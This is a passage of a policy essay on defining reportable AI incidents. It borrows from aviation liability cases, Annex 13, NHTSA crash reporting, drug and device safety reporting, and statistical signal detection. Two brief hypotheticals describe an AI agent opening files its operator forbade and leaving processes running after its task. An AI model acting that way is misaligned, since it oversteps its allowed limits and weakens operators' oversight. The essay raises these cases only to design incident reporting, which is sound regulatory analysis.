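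The judges replied that "unusual" and "unexpected" are different conditions, and that either is enough. A solar eclipse is unusual, but people expect it if astronomers have forecast it. The staircase could be common in the industry and still surprise the person walking down it. They held that an event is unexpected if a reasonable passenger with ordinary experience of commercial flying would not expect it. They sent the case back for a jury to decide.

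The judges favoured passengers over the industry partly for economic reasons. An airline can foresee that a certain number of people will stumble on a high last step, and can spread the cost over all its fares. The judges thought it would be perverse to treat that foresight as a reason to leave the cost with the passenger. This is a strong argument for a compensation scheme, but it would also support paying for many injuries that involve no surprise, such as blood clots, so it cannot by itself settle what counts as an "accident".

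England's High Court also uses the standard of a reasonable passenger, but assumes that passenger is better informed. In *Arthern v Ryanair* (2023), a man slipped in the galley on a mixture of water and de-icing fluid that passengers had brought in on their shoes. Deka Chambers' *The interpretation of the word ‘Accident’* (2023) explains that Mrs Justice Farbey upheld the decision against him because passengers boarding after de-icing in cold weather could be expected to bring in a lot of liquid. She gave the EU's stairs ruling little weight because its reasoning was brief.

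Her reasonable passenger has "reasonable knowledge of established or common airline practice", according to Kennedys' *Clarity provided on test for unusual and unexpected event under Montreal Convention*. Kennedys, the law firm that acted for Ryanair, expects evidence of common practice to become the main area of dispute. If so, the industry's view, which the First Circuit rejected, matters again because the passenger is assumed to know common airline practice.

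Evidence that a hazard was known can then weaken the claim of the person it injures. The Irish Examiner's *Ryanair cabin supervisor who slipped on de-icing fluid awarded €85k* reports on an employee who won damages after a similar fall. The judge noted that Ryanair had recorded three injuries to cabin crew from such slips in the previous two months. Such a record helps an employee show that the airline should have done something, but under Farbey's test it works against a passenger because it helps to show that the fluid was nothing out of the ordinary.

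### The airline's own rules

Carmelo Labbadia, a 72-year-old consultant engineer, flew from London to Milan in February 2015. He had made the trip about every five weeks for 15 years. It was snowing when he arrived, and the rear stairs had no canopy. He slipped on compacted snow and fractured his shoulder and pelvis.

In the High Court's *Labbadia v Alitalia* (2019), the deputy judge, Margaret Obi, found that the accident was the airport staff's decision to use stairs without a canopy, put them against the aircraft and let people off without clearing them. She did not treat the snow itself as an accident, because snow in Milan in winter was a "state of affairs". The airport's operating manual required staff to remove snow and ice first. She held that because they had not done so, this was not the aircraft's normal operation.

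Because of the manual, Obi could call the event abnormal without finding out why nobody had cleared the snow. She didn't even need to know which stairs the airport had used, which it had no duty to record. Both sides had agreed that fault and reasonable care were irrelevant to the decision. Yet the event was abnormal because staff had broken a rule, as in *Olympic Airways v. Husain*. Labbadia might have had a harder case at an airport whose manual did not mention snow.

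Judges already rely on manuals and the idea of a reasonable person, so one could argue that they should borrow openly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Courts have spent a long time working out what a reasonable person would foresee and which consequences are too remote from an act to count. Applying those principles might make rulings easier to predict than searching for the right "event" does.

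English judges have resisted this because the Convention is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere. Lord Hobhouse, in a passage the Court of Appeal quotes in *Barclay*, wrote that national rules differ and that relying on them would defeat uniformity and complicate simple issues. The objection is less serious for a country writing its own AI law, which has only one system of tort law to consider. But tort principles are designed to decide who should pay after the evidence has been gathered, and a hospital applying them on day 1 would have to judge its own conduct before it could tell whether to report.

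Some later cases have raised similar questions. According to the law reporters ICLR, the EU court held in 2023 that inadequate first aid, given after a jug of coffee fell on a passenger, was part of the same accident because it followed so closely in time and place. In 2025 the passenger group FlyersRights (2025) asked an American appeals court to reverse a ruling in favour of American Airlines in a case where, the group said, crew had broken emergency protocols during a passenger's medical crisis.

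In other disputes, the court does not have to apply the definition. In *Wuchner v British Airways Plc* (2024), heard in the County Court at Central London, a man carrying four coffees to a Heathrow gate had slipped on Baileys that another passenger had spilled. British Airways admitted liability under Article 17, so the parties argued about his own carelessness and whether a cap of about £120,000 applied to his claim of more than £5 million.

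### A baseline for a statistical model

Anyone who saw the cup tip over knew that it was not supposed to, even without knowing the cause. Errors by AI models can be much less obvious. When the triage tool rates a breathless patient as low risk, the nurse cannot tell from the rating whether the tool has made an error, because some breathless patients are low risk. A rule could follow the EU court and cover unexplained events, but it would still need a baseline, a description of normal operation that shows which events are unusual. The air cases suggest three possible baselines: what the affected person expects, what the operator's rules allow, and what the maker specifies.

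**The patient's expectation.** A reasonable patient expects the tool to recognise a dangerous illness. By that standard, a death soon after a low rating is unexpected, and the hospital knows enough to say so on day 1. But if the reasonable patient knows about common practice, as Farbey's reasonable passenger does, they know that triage tools miss some sick people, and a miss is no longer unexpected. This baseline can make nearly every bad outcome reportable or almost none, depending on how much the law assumes the patient knows.

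Vendors could also influence what patients should expect. The First Circuit thought the absence of a warning was relevant to what Moore should have expected on the stairs, so a vendor could put up a notice that its tool makes mistakes and argue that patients should expect them. The notice would not make the tool safer, and a patient struggling to breathe can hardly look for another emergency department.

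**The operator's limits.** The hospital might require staff to enter a blood-oxygen reading before using the tool. The blank field in the log would then be a departure from normal operation, as the uncleared stairs were in Milan.

This baseline suits AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) particularly well. If a company forbids an agent to open certain files and the agent opens one, it has crossed a limit whatever the reason. One weakness is that operators write their own rules. A hospital with a strict protocol will have more breaches to report than one with a vague protocol, and may regret having written it. Another is that serious harm can happen while everyone follows the rules.

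**The maker's specification** seems the most objective baseline, and it worked well in YL's case because a flight recorder measures the load on each landing, and anyone can compare 1.8 with 2. But a statistical model's accuracy figure describes many outputs together, so it can't be used in the same way to judge a single output.

Suppose the vendor specifies that the triage tool recognises 95% of critically ill patients, and the hospital sees 40 such patients a month. The expected number of misses is

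40 × 0.05 = 2 a month.

The patient who died was one of those misses. The specification doesn't show whether this was one of the two misses the vendor predicted or a sign of a fault in the tool. Even a month with many misses may not settle the question. If misses are independent of one another, a tool that meets its specification exactly has about a 14% chance of four or more in a month, at least double the expected number.

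Over a year, the hospital would expect 24 misses among 480 critically ill patients, and 48 would be very strong evidence that the tool was performing worse than specified. But by then the hospital would have been getting bad ratings for a year, and it can count the misses only if it follows up the patients the tool rated as low risk.

The fault may also be in the specification, as it would be if the vendor had meant the tool to read blanks as normal. The EU court's test for landings partly addresses this, because a landing had to follow best practice as well as stay within the manufacturer's limits. But a family that relied on best practice would be arguing about fault, and could do so only after someone had found out how the tool handled blanks.

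The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may have no relevant figure. An aircraft manufacturer knows that its aircraft will have to land, but a chatbot's maker cannot list every task people will use it for, and so cannot state an error rate for each. The same question can also produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next, which makes it harder to say what the normal answer would have been.

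A reporting rule can use more than one baseline. The judges in both *Moore* and *Arthern* accepted that an event can qualify by being either unusual or unexpected, and a rule for AI could also use alternatives. It could require a report when a serious outcome would surprise a reasonable patient *or* when the system or its users went outside the operator's limits. It could reserve the maker's error rate for checking totals over several months. The alternatives would produce some unnecessary reports, including some about deaths that no tool or nurse could have prevented. But the hospital could report the triage death on day 1, two weeks before anyone noticed the blank field.

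## Definitions built on a time window and an outcome

A rule can also avoid the question of what counts as normal operation by requiring a report whenever a specified bad outcome occurs during a specified period when a system is in use. A person applying this window test needs to know when the system was in use and when the harm happened, but not why it happened. Air accident investigators have long used such a test, and the US road safety regulator has applied another to automated driving since 2021.

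### From boarding to disembarking

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out which occurrences a state must investigate. It defines an accident as an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone who boarded has left. The US Supreme Court refused to use this definition for liability in *Saks*. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), guidance from the UK government, also gives a time window for unmanned aircraft, which opens when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight and closes when it has come to rest and its main propulsion system is off.

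Within the window, an event qualifies if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, the aircraft suffers serious damage, or the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible. If an airliner disappears over an ocean, the duty to investigate applies even though nobody knows what happened to it.

Annex 13 has a separate category for near misses, which it calls serious incidents (the EU AI Act uses the same term for something else). Singapore's Ministry of Transport defines one as an incident with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident", within the same window. According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, illustrates this kind of difference with a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. The fire is an incident,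 but if it burns the crew it is an accident. Near misses take more judgement to identify, because someone has to estimate how close the accident was. The annex lists examples to help, such as near collisions and take-offs from a closed runway.

The annex also says that an investigation's only aim is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This makes a broad definition easier for airlines to accept, since calling an event an accident does not accuse anyone.

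### How the exclusions bring cause back

The injury part of the definition has a causal condition as well as a time window. The person must have been hurt "as a result of" being in the aircraft, touching part of it or being exposed to jet blast. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), lists exceptions for injuries from natural causes, injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the areas open to passengers and crew.

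When a passenger dies in their seat during a flight, the death counts as an accident if fumes leaked into the cabin, but not if the passenger had a heart attack. The crew may be unable to tell which happened, and a post-mortem takes time, so anyone who waited for certainty would be in the same position as the hospital after the triage death.

Some exclusion for deaths from natural causes is still sensible, because millions of people fly every day and a few will die on board of ordinary illnesses, which air accident investigators can do nothing about. The difficulty is how to treat a death whose cause is still unknown. A drafter borrowing the wording for an AI law could make such a death reportable unless and until someone establishes a natural cause.

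Annex 13 excludes injuries that people inflict on each other, so the indecent assault that English judges accepted as an Article 17 accident would not be an Annex 13 accident. But the exclusions do not apply to damage to the aircraft. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a French mountainside in 2015, the French air accident bureau investigated it as an accident.

### Thirty seconds before a crash

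The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had a reporting rule before it adopted a window test. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the earlier rule required manufacturers to report a death only if a third party was already alleging a defect. The reports came quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automated driving. NHTSA concluded that they arrived too late and contained too little information to reveal defects in the new systems.

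In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order to named manufacturers and operators. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to stay fully engaged. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the crash had one of these outcomes:

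| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
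| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The order does require a link between the vehicle and the crash. A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if it contributed to another vehicle's collision, for example by braking suddenly. But an allegation that it contributed is enough. The reporting period starts when the company receives alleged facts from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified them. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay them.

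According to the same notice, the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand control between the system and the driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is driving. Crash data suggest that the window matters. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed four years of reports on automated driving systems, including 1,437 crashes of light vehicles. Subtracting the crashes in which the system was engaged at impact leaves 132, or about 9%. In most of these, a safety driver had deliberately taken over.

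A rule limited to the moment of impact would have excluded all 132 crashes, including some of the more worrying ones. In rear-end crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the test vehicle hit the other one in 14 of 45 cases when the safety driver had taken over beforehand, compared with 14 of 504 when there was no safety driver. The figures don't show whether the software had created a dangerous situation or the driver handled a safe one badly, which is a good reason to collect reports of these crashes.

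### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 amendment made the order less demanding. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. The one-day deadline meant keeping staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reports, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

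In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It asked for a three-year renewal of its permission to collect the reports, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It rejected adding near misses because of the extra work for companies. Under the order, companies therefore don't have to report a robotaxi that misses a child by a few centimetres, unless it hits something else or contributes to another vehicle's crash. By contrast, a comparable near miss between two airliners could be a serious incident under Annex 13.

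### Why the counts are not crash rates

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours, and that the whole scheme, including updates, costs the industry about $2.4 million a year in labour. This is cheap for a national warning system, partly because companies don't have to investigate a crash before reporting it.

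These totals don't show which company's cars are safest, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate (2 per million miles) than one with 20 crashes in 2 million miles (10 per million), even though its total is five times as high.

The totals also depend on what each company can find out. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, says that some manufacturers receive detailed crash data almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A manufacturer with good records can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor records. An AI law with a window test would have the same problem unless it required companies to keep logs.

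Many of the reports also concern crashes that the automated vehicle probably did little to cause. In Wiacek's data, the automated vehicle was in front in 97% of rear-end crashes and was stationary in about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged. But a car that stops for no good reason can cause the car behind to hit it, and NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary.

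The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tried to use the reports to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers. In its comments to the regulator, IIHS (2026) explained that its study had to exclude 25% of the unique records, because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people normally report to the police. That leaves

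0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17,

or about one record in six. The study used data that IIHS distinguishes from the newer reports under the $1,000 threshold, and it is unsure how well those match police data.

IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures. NHTSA refused, saying that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable if the aim is to find individual crashes worth investigating. But a defect that made every car in a fleet slightly more likely to crash might produce no striking crash, and its main sign would be a rise in crashes per mile.

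### What "in operation" would mean for other AI

McGregor points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, whereas people can use AI in any context. The AI Incident Database therefore did not adopt a fixed definition like aviation's. According to its *Defining an "AI Incident"*, editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases come in. This works for a public catalogue, but a company facing a fine needs to know in advance what it has to report.

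A time window is easy to define for the triage tool. The software logs the time of each rating and the hospital records the time of each death, so a rule could cover any death within 24 hours of a low rating. The death of the patient with the blood clot would be reportable on day 1. Nobody would have to decide whether the rating was wrong, or whether the nurse would have chosen a different one.

Limiting the rule to low ratings reduces the number of reports. In the earlier example, the hospital saw 40 critically ill patients a month and the tool missed two. Suppose a quarter of critically ill patients die within a day, whatever their rating. A rule covering deaths after *any* rating would produce about ten reports a month from this group, while a rule covering only deaths after low ratings would produce about one every two months. The narrower rule would exclude a patient who died on the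 third day. It might also exclude a patient whom the tool rated correctly but who waited too long behind healthier people it had rated as more urgent.

AI agents can also have a fairly clear period of operation. The window for unmanned aircraft is a useful model because it depends on the state of the machine rather than on whether anyone is aboard. An agent's window could open when it receives a task and close when the agent and every process it started have stopped. The window includes those processes because an agent may finish its task but leave a program running.

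Other uses have no natural point at which to close the window. An AI model might write software for a water company, and the software might fail two years later, when the model is no longer running and the company may have replaced it. A lender's model might take a second to wrongly refuse someone a loan, and that person might lose their home the following winter. A window that closed when the model stopped would miss both cases, while one long enough to catch them would also include many unrelated failures and evictions. For the heaviest users of a recommendation system that chooses what people see on their phones, the model runs so often that the window would hardly ever close.

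### The arithmetic of coincidence

Chatbots show how badly a window test can fail when use is constant and the outcome is common. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users who die by suicide at that rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on it. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year,

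or about 1,700 a week. If everyone used the chatbot at least once a week, a rule covering suicides within seven days of use would make every one of these deaths reportable. In less than six weeks, the company would owe more reports than NHTSA expects in a year for all automated driving in the United States.

A shorter window reduces the expected number of coincidences, which is the number of users times the rate of the outcome times the share of time the window is open. The table assumes that each person uses the chatbot for half an hour a week, at a random time.

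| How long the window stays open after use | Share of the week covered | Coincidental deaths a week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | about 1,700 |
| 24 hours | 24.5 / 168 ≈ 15% | about 250 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 / 168 ≈ 0.9% | about 15 |

Fifteen reports a week might be manageable, but the one-hour window would miss someone whose condition worsened over months of conversations and who died two days after the last one. The assumption of random timing is also doubtful, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot in their last hours. Even a harmless chatbot could then produce more than 15 reports a week. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is always inside the 24-hour window.

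Collecting all 1,700 reports wouldn't easily reveal a harmful chatbot either. Suppose it caused 50 additional deaths a week. If the deaths are independent, chance alone makes the weekly total vary by about √1,700 ≈ 41 in either direction, so a week with 1,750 deaths would look ordinary. Over a year the additional deaths would total 2,600, which is far more than chance would explain but only about 3% of the expected 90,000. To notice them, somebody would have to know the users' normal suicide rate to within less than 3%, and suicide rates differ between countries and age groups by much more than that. The chatbot might also prevent some suicides, which would hide part of the harm in the total.

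Time-window tests work much better when the outcome is rare without the system. Few people suffer a serious injury in the 30 seconds after they stop using a driver assistance system unless there has been a crash. Vaccine compensation schemes similarly pair a time window with particular injuries instead of covering any illness that follows a vaccination. Suicide is too common for a time window to work across a billion users, and copying Annex 13's exclusion for self-inflicted injuries would be the worst solution because it would remove every suicide from the rule.

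A chatbot company would not learn of most of these deaths. It would see only that someone had stopped logging in. If the law copied NHTSA's approach to notice, the company would have to report only the deaths that a relative, a journalist or a lawyer had told it about. That might reduce the reports to a number a regulator could read, but mostly because people tend to contact the company when they suspect that the chatbot was involved in the death.

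## Reporting on suspicion and judging cause afterwards

Medicine regulators deliberately rely on the kind of suspicion that leads a relative to contact a chatbot company. Doctors and patients report harm that a drug may have caused, the drug's seller forwards the serious reports within days, and experts judge the cause later. The experts may never determine whether the drug harmed a particular patient, but by comparing thousands of reports they can find harms that they could not identify from any single case.

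### Adverse events and adverse reactions

The basic definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, defines an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. If someone takes a hay fever tablet and breaks a leg the next day, the broken leg is an adverse event.

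An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response to a medicine, where "response" means that a causal relationship is "at least a reasonable possibility". The broken leg might be an adverse reaction if the tablet makes people dizzy. This definition includes a causal link but requires very little certainty about it.

A company that had to report every adverse event would be reporting most of the illnesses of everyone who takes its drugs. Under the guideline, what it must report depends instead on how it heard about the event. If a doctor or patient gets in touch unprompted, the report counts as a suspected reaction even if they said nothing about the cause, presumably because people seldom write to a drug company about an illness unless they suspect the drug. If the company sought the information itself, for instance through a patient support programme, it has to report the event only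 if it or the patient's doctor thinks a causal link is reasonably possible. By analogy, an email from a worried relative to a chatbot company would count as suspicion, but if the company's software picked a phrase out of millions of conversations, someone would have to assess it first.

A report needs only an event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Once anyone working for the company has these, the company has 15 days to report the event if it is both serious and unexpected. An event is unexpected if the medicine's label does not mention it, and a company that is unsure has to treat the event as unexpected. If new medical information arrives, the company has another 15 days to submit a follow-up report.

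These definitions would not fit the triage tool well. Drugs mostly harm people through their effects on the body, but the tool missed a blood clot that was already there. The nearest equivalent in the guideline is "lack of efficacy", which on its own is reportable only where local rules require it. The same rule applies when the company knows only that someone died, which is roughly what the hospital knows on day 1. An AI law that borrowed the wording would need to add missed diagnoses explicitly.

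### Devices that may have contributed

The US rule on medical devices comes closer to fitting the triage case, assuming that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the tool as a device. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a hospital must report a patient's death if there are reasonable grounds to think that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to" it. The hospital then has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer.

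The rule defines "caused or contributed" to include cases where the device "may have been a factor", so the wording allows for doubt twice. It also lists inadequate design and user error among the ways a device can contribute. The vendor therefore couldn't avoid having to report by arguing that the tool had worked as designed, or that the nurse should have filled in the oxygen field.

An opinion can be enough to suggest that the device was involved. The hospital does not have to report if it has information that would lead someone qualified to make a medical judgement to conclude that the device did *not* contribute. On day 1 nobody can conclude that about the triage tool, because nobody knows what the patient died of. That uncertainty is a reason to report, though it would be a reason to wait if the rule said "caused by".

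The people who can rule out a device as a cause include the hospital's own risk managers and engineers, who may not want to report. However, the hospital must keep the information they relied on, and FDA staff can inspect it.

Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This covers some near misses, but "malfunction" means failing to meet specifications or to perform as intended. If the vendor intended the tool to read blanks as normal, it could say that there was no malfunction and that it did not have to report anything until a patient was seriously hurt.

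The manufacturer's duty to report begins before its duty to find the cause. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the current Code of Federal Regulations, gives it 30 days to report an event, requires it to investigate and evaluate the cause, and lets it send missing information later. The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase, "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, though this arguably sets a higher threshold than "may have".

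A rule like this makes companies report deaths that they don't believe their products caused, so it would be unfair to treat the reports as confessions. Under the device rule, a report is therefore not necessarily an admission, and the company may deny that its device contributed to the death. With a few exceptions, the FDA may not reveal which hospital sent a report. These protections are limited because lawyers can read the reports that the FDA publishes, though trade secrets and personal details are removed.

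### Grading the cause

After the report, somebody has to judge how likely it is that the drug was responsible. A widely used scale comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, sets out its six grades, which look like this in simplified form:

| Grade | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, disease and other drugs cannot explain the event, and stopping the drug had a plausible effect. If necessary, the event also returned when the patient took the drug again |
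| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and stopping the drug had a reasonable effect |
| Possible | The timing fits, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

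A suspicion standard sets the duty to report at about "possible", where something else could still explain the event. The triage death would probably be rated "conditional" on day 1. It might never get beyond "possible", because disease plainly explains the death, and the question is whether the tool should have led to treatment in time.

A suspected cause is easier to retest with software than with drugs. Doctors are reluctant to give a patient a drug again if it may have nearly killed them, but the vendor can re-enter the dead patient's details into the tool repeatedly, with and without an oxygen reading, if it has the original log and the same version of the software. This would show whether the blank field changed the rating, but not whether a higher rating would have saved the patient.

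Experts often disagree about these grades. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced clinicians and pharmacists grade 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. Two of them graded each case on the WHO scale, and their grades matched in 34 cases. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. Individual habits seem to have contributed to the disagreement, since one rater leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and another towards "unlikely".

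More precise questions didn't improve agreement. When the same people used a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that its developers had found reliable, they agreed in only 22 of the 48 cases, with a kappa of 0.27. The study is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it gives reason to doubt that a detailed checklist will make causal judgements consistent.

The grades also show how many reports a stricter trigger would lose. On the WHO scale, the raters gave 8 verdicts of "certain", 11 of "probable" and 30 of "possible". A rule that required reports only from "probable" upwards would have kept 19 of these and lost 30. The other 47 of the 96 verdicts were "unlikely" or "unassessable", so for about half of these suspicions the raters did not find even a possible causal link.

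### Missing reports, noise and misreading

A duty to report suspicions does not guarantee that people will report them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review by Hazell and colleagues in which as many as 94% of reactions went unreported. Severe reactions go unreported too. Over six years, doctors in Canada saw 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. According to *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety*, people fail to report mainly because they don't know that they should, find it difficult, think the reaction is minor or fear the consequences.

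People who do report may be wrong. The US government has collected reports of harm after vaccination since 1990 in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can submit a report, and NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation* explains that nobody checks the reports before they enter the database. Skipping verification avoids delay, as it does with the crash reports that NHTSA collects, but it also lets coincidences and hearsay into VAERS.

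The database is public, and opponents of vaccination have long presented its totals as proof of harm (*What VAERS Can and Can't Do*, 2023). Senator Ron Johnson claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had killed 3.9 million Americans, which IBTimes UK's *Fact Check* found to be false. The calculation counted worldwide data as American and multiplied the reported deaths by a pre-pandemic factor meant to correct for under-reporting of all adverse events.

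No single factor could make that correction, because reporting rates vary so much. The count of Canadian skin reactions would have to be multiplied by 1 / 0.04 = 25. At one Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, which gives a factor of about 1.4. Even the right factor would only estimate how many people died after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused their deaths.

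An AI regulator could prevent some of this by keeping its reports secret, but then outsiders couldn't check its conclusions. In November 2025 a senior FDA official, Vinay Prasad, wrote in a memo that COVID-19 vaccination had killed children in the United States. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) noted the following month that the public had yet to see how FDA researchers had reached that conclusion. A regulator may well be right that a product caused a reported death, but it needs evidence beyond the report, and other people need to see that evidence. Publishing both the reports and the assessments seems better than publishing either alone.

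### The proportional reporting ratio

Despite these faults, unverified reports can reveal a harm that can't be seen in any single case. The airline passengers with blood clots lost in court because they couldn't point to anything abnormal on their own flights. A statistician could still find evidence of harm in an abnormal number of clots across many flights.

One of the simplest tools is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a particular harm with the share for all other products:

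| | Reports of this harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This system | a | b |
| Other systems | c | d |

The ratio is (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)). Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one chatbot, of which 30 concern self-harm, and 9,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 90 do. The ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (90 / 9,000) = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

The share of reports that involve self-harm is three times as high for this chatbot as for the others. The calculation does not include how many people use the chatbot, so the result does not mean that it is three times as dangerous. But regulators often don't have user numbers, so a method that works without them is useful.

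The ratio also survives some kinds of under-reporting. If this chatbot's users reported everything half as often, the regulator would have 15 self-harm reports out of 500, and the ratio would still be 3. Other changes in reporting distort it badly, even if the actual harm stays the same:

| What changes | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (30 / 1,000) / (90 / 9,000) | 3 |
| News coverage doubles the self-harm reports about this chatbot | (60 / 1,030) / (90 / 9,000) | 5.8 |
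| An easy complaints button brings in 2,000 trivial reports about this chatbot | (30 / 3,000) / (90 / 9,000) | 1 |
| News coverage quadruples the self-harm reports about the other chatbots | (30 / 1,000) / (360 / 9,270) | 0.8 |

A company could therefore hide a real problem by encouraging people to complain about typos. The ratio also would not reveal a flaw that every chatbot shared, because it only compares chatbots with one another.

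These distortions are hard to remove. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which used about 20,000 German reports, mentions media attention, changes in the law and the Weber effect, in which a drug's novelty affects how much people report about it. It concludes that nobody can work out how much each contributes to the totals. The Weber effect could be worse for AI because companies may replace a model within months, so a regulator would often be comparing a new product with older ones.

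Another difficulty is that ratios based on few reports are unreliable. Three self-harm reports out of 100 also give a ratio of 3, but if the true share were 1%, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. A regulator checking 500 such combinations of product and harm could expect about 40 false alarms. Bayesian methods reduce the problem by pulling ratios based on few reports back towards 1, but they may delay the detection of a real harm.

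The choice of method can become political. In September 2026 The BMJ, a medical journal, published an investigation alleging that the algorithm for spotting safety signals after COVID-19 vaccination was flawed and that the FDA had ignored this. Gorski (2026) attacked the article in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*. The competing methods in the dispute were the reporting ratio and a Bayesian method. An AI regulator would do well to publish its method and its threshold for raising an alarm before the first controversial case.

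### Finding who is being harmed

Several researchers have proposed similar reporting for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, very severe events and voluntary reports of the rest. They worry that a broad or vague duty would discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. Their proposal reduces the number of reports by restricting which outcomes must be reported, and a hospital can usually see the outcome on day 1. It therefore doesn't need to require a stricter causal link as well.

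Reports need to be pooled as well as collected. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation (2025)* argues that many reporting systems never deliberately pool their reports, and that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases. Pooling matters most when an AI system treats one group worse than others. For example, a person whose loan application is rejected cannot tell from their own case whether the lender's model is biased.

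*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such groups. It flags any group whose share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is chosen in advance. The regulator needs to know what share of the users each group makes up, but not the total number of users.

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members are readier to report. In symbols,

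share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting,

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β / b. For example, suppose a group makes up 1.75 times as large a share of the reports as of the users, and files at most 25% more reports per harm than average. Its risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

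Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator will want to check after each one. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking eventually produces a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use tests that allow for this. One works like a gambler who bets, report by report, that a group is over-represented. If it isn't, the gambler is unlikely ever to win much. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging any of 29 groups below 10%, they flag a group only once the gambler has multiplied the original stake by 29 / 0.1 = 290.

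Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Researchers later confirmed that young men were most at risk, and Dai and colleagues think their test might have found this with less data.

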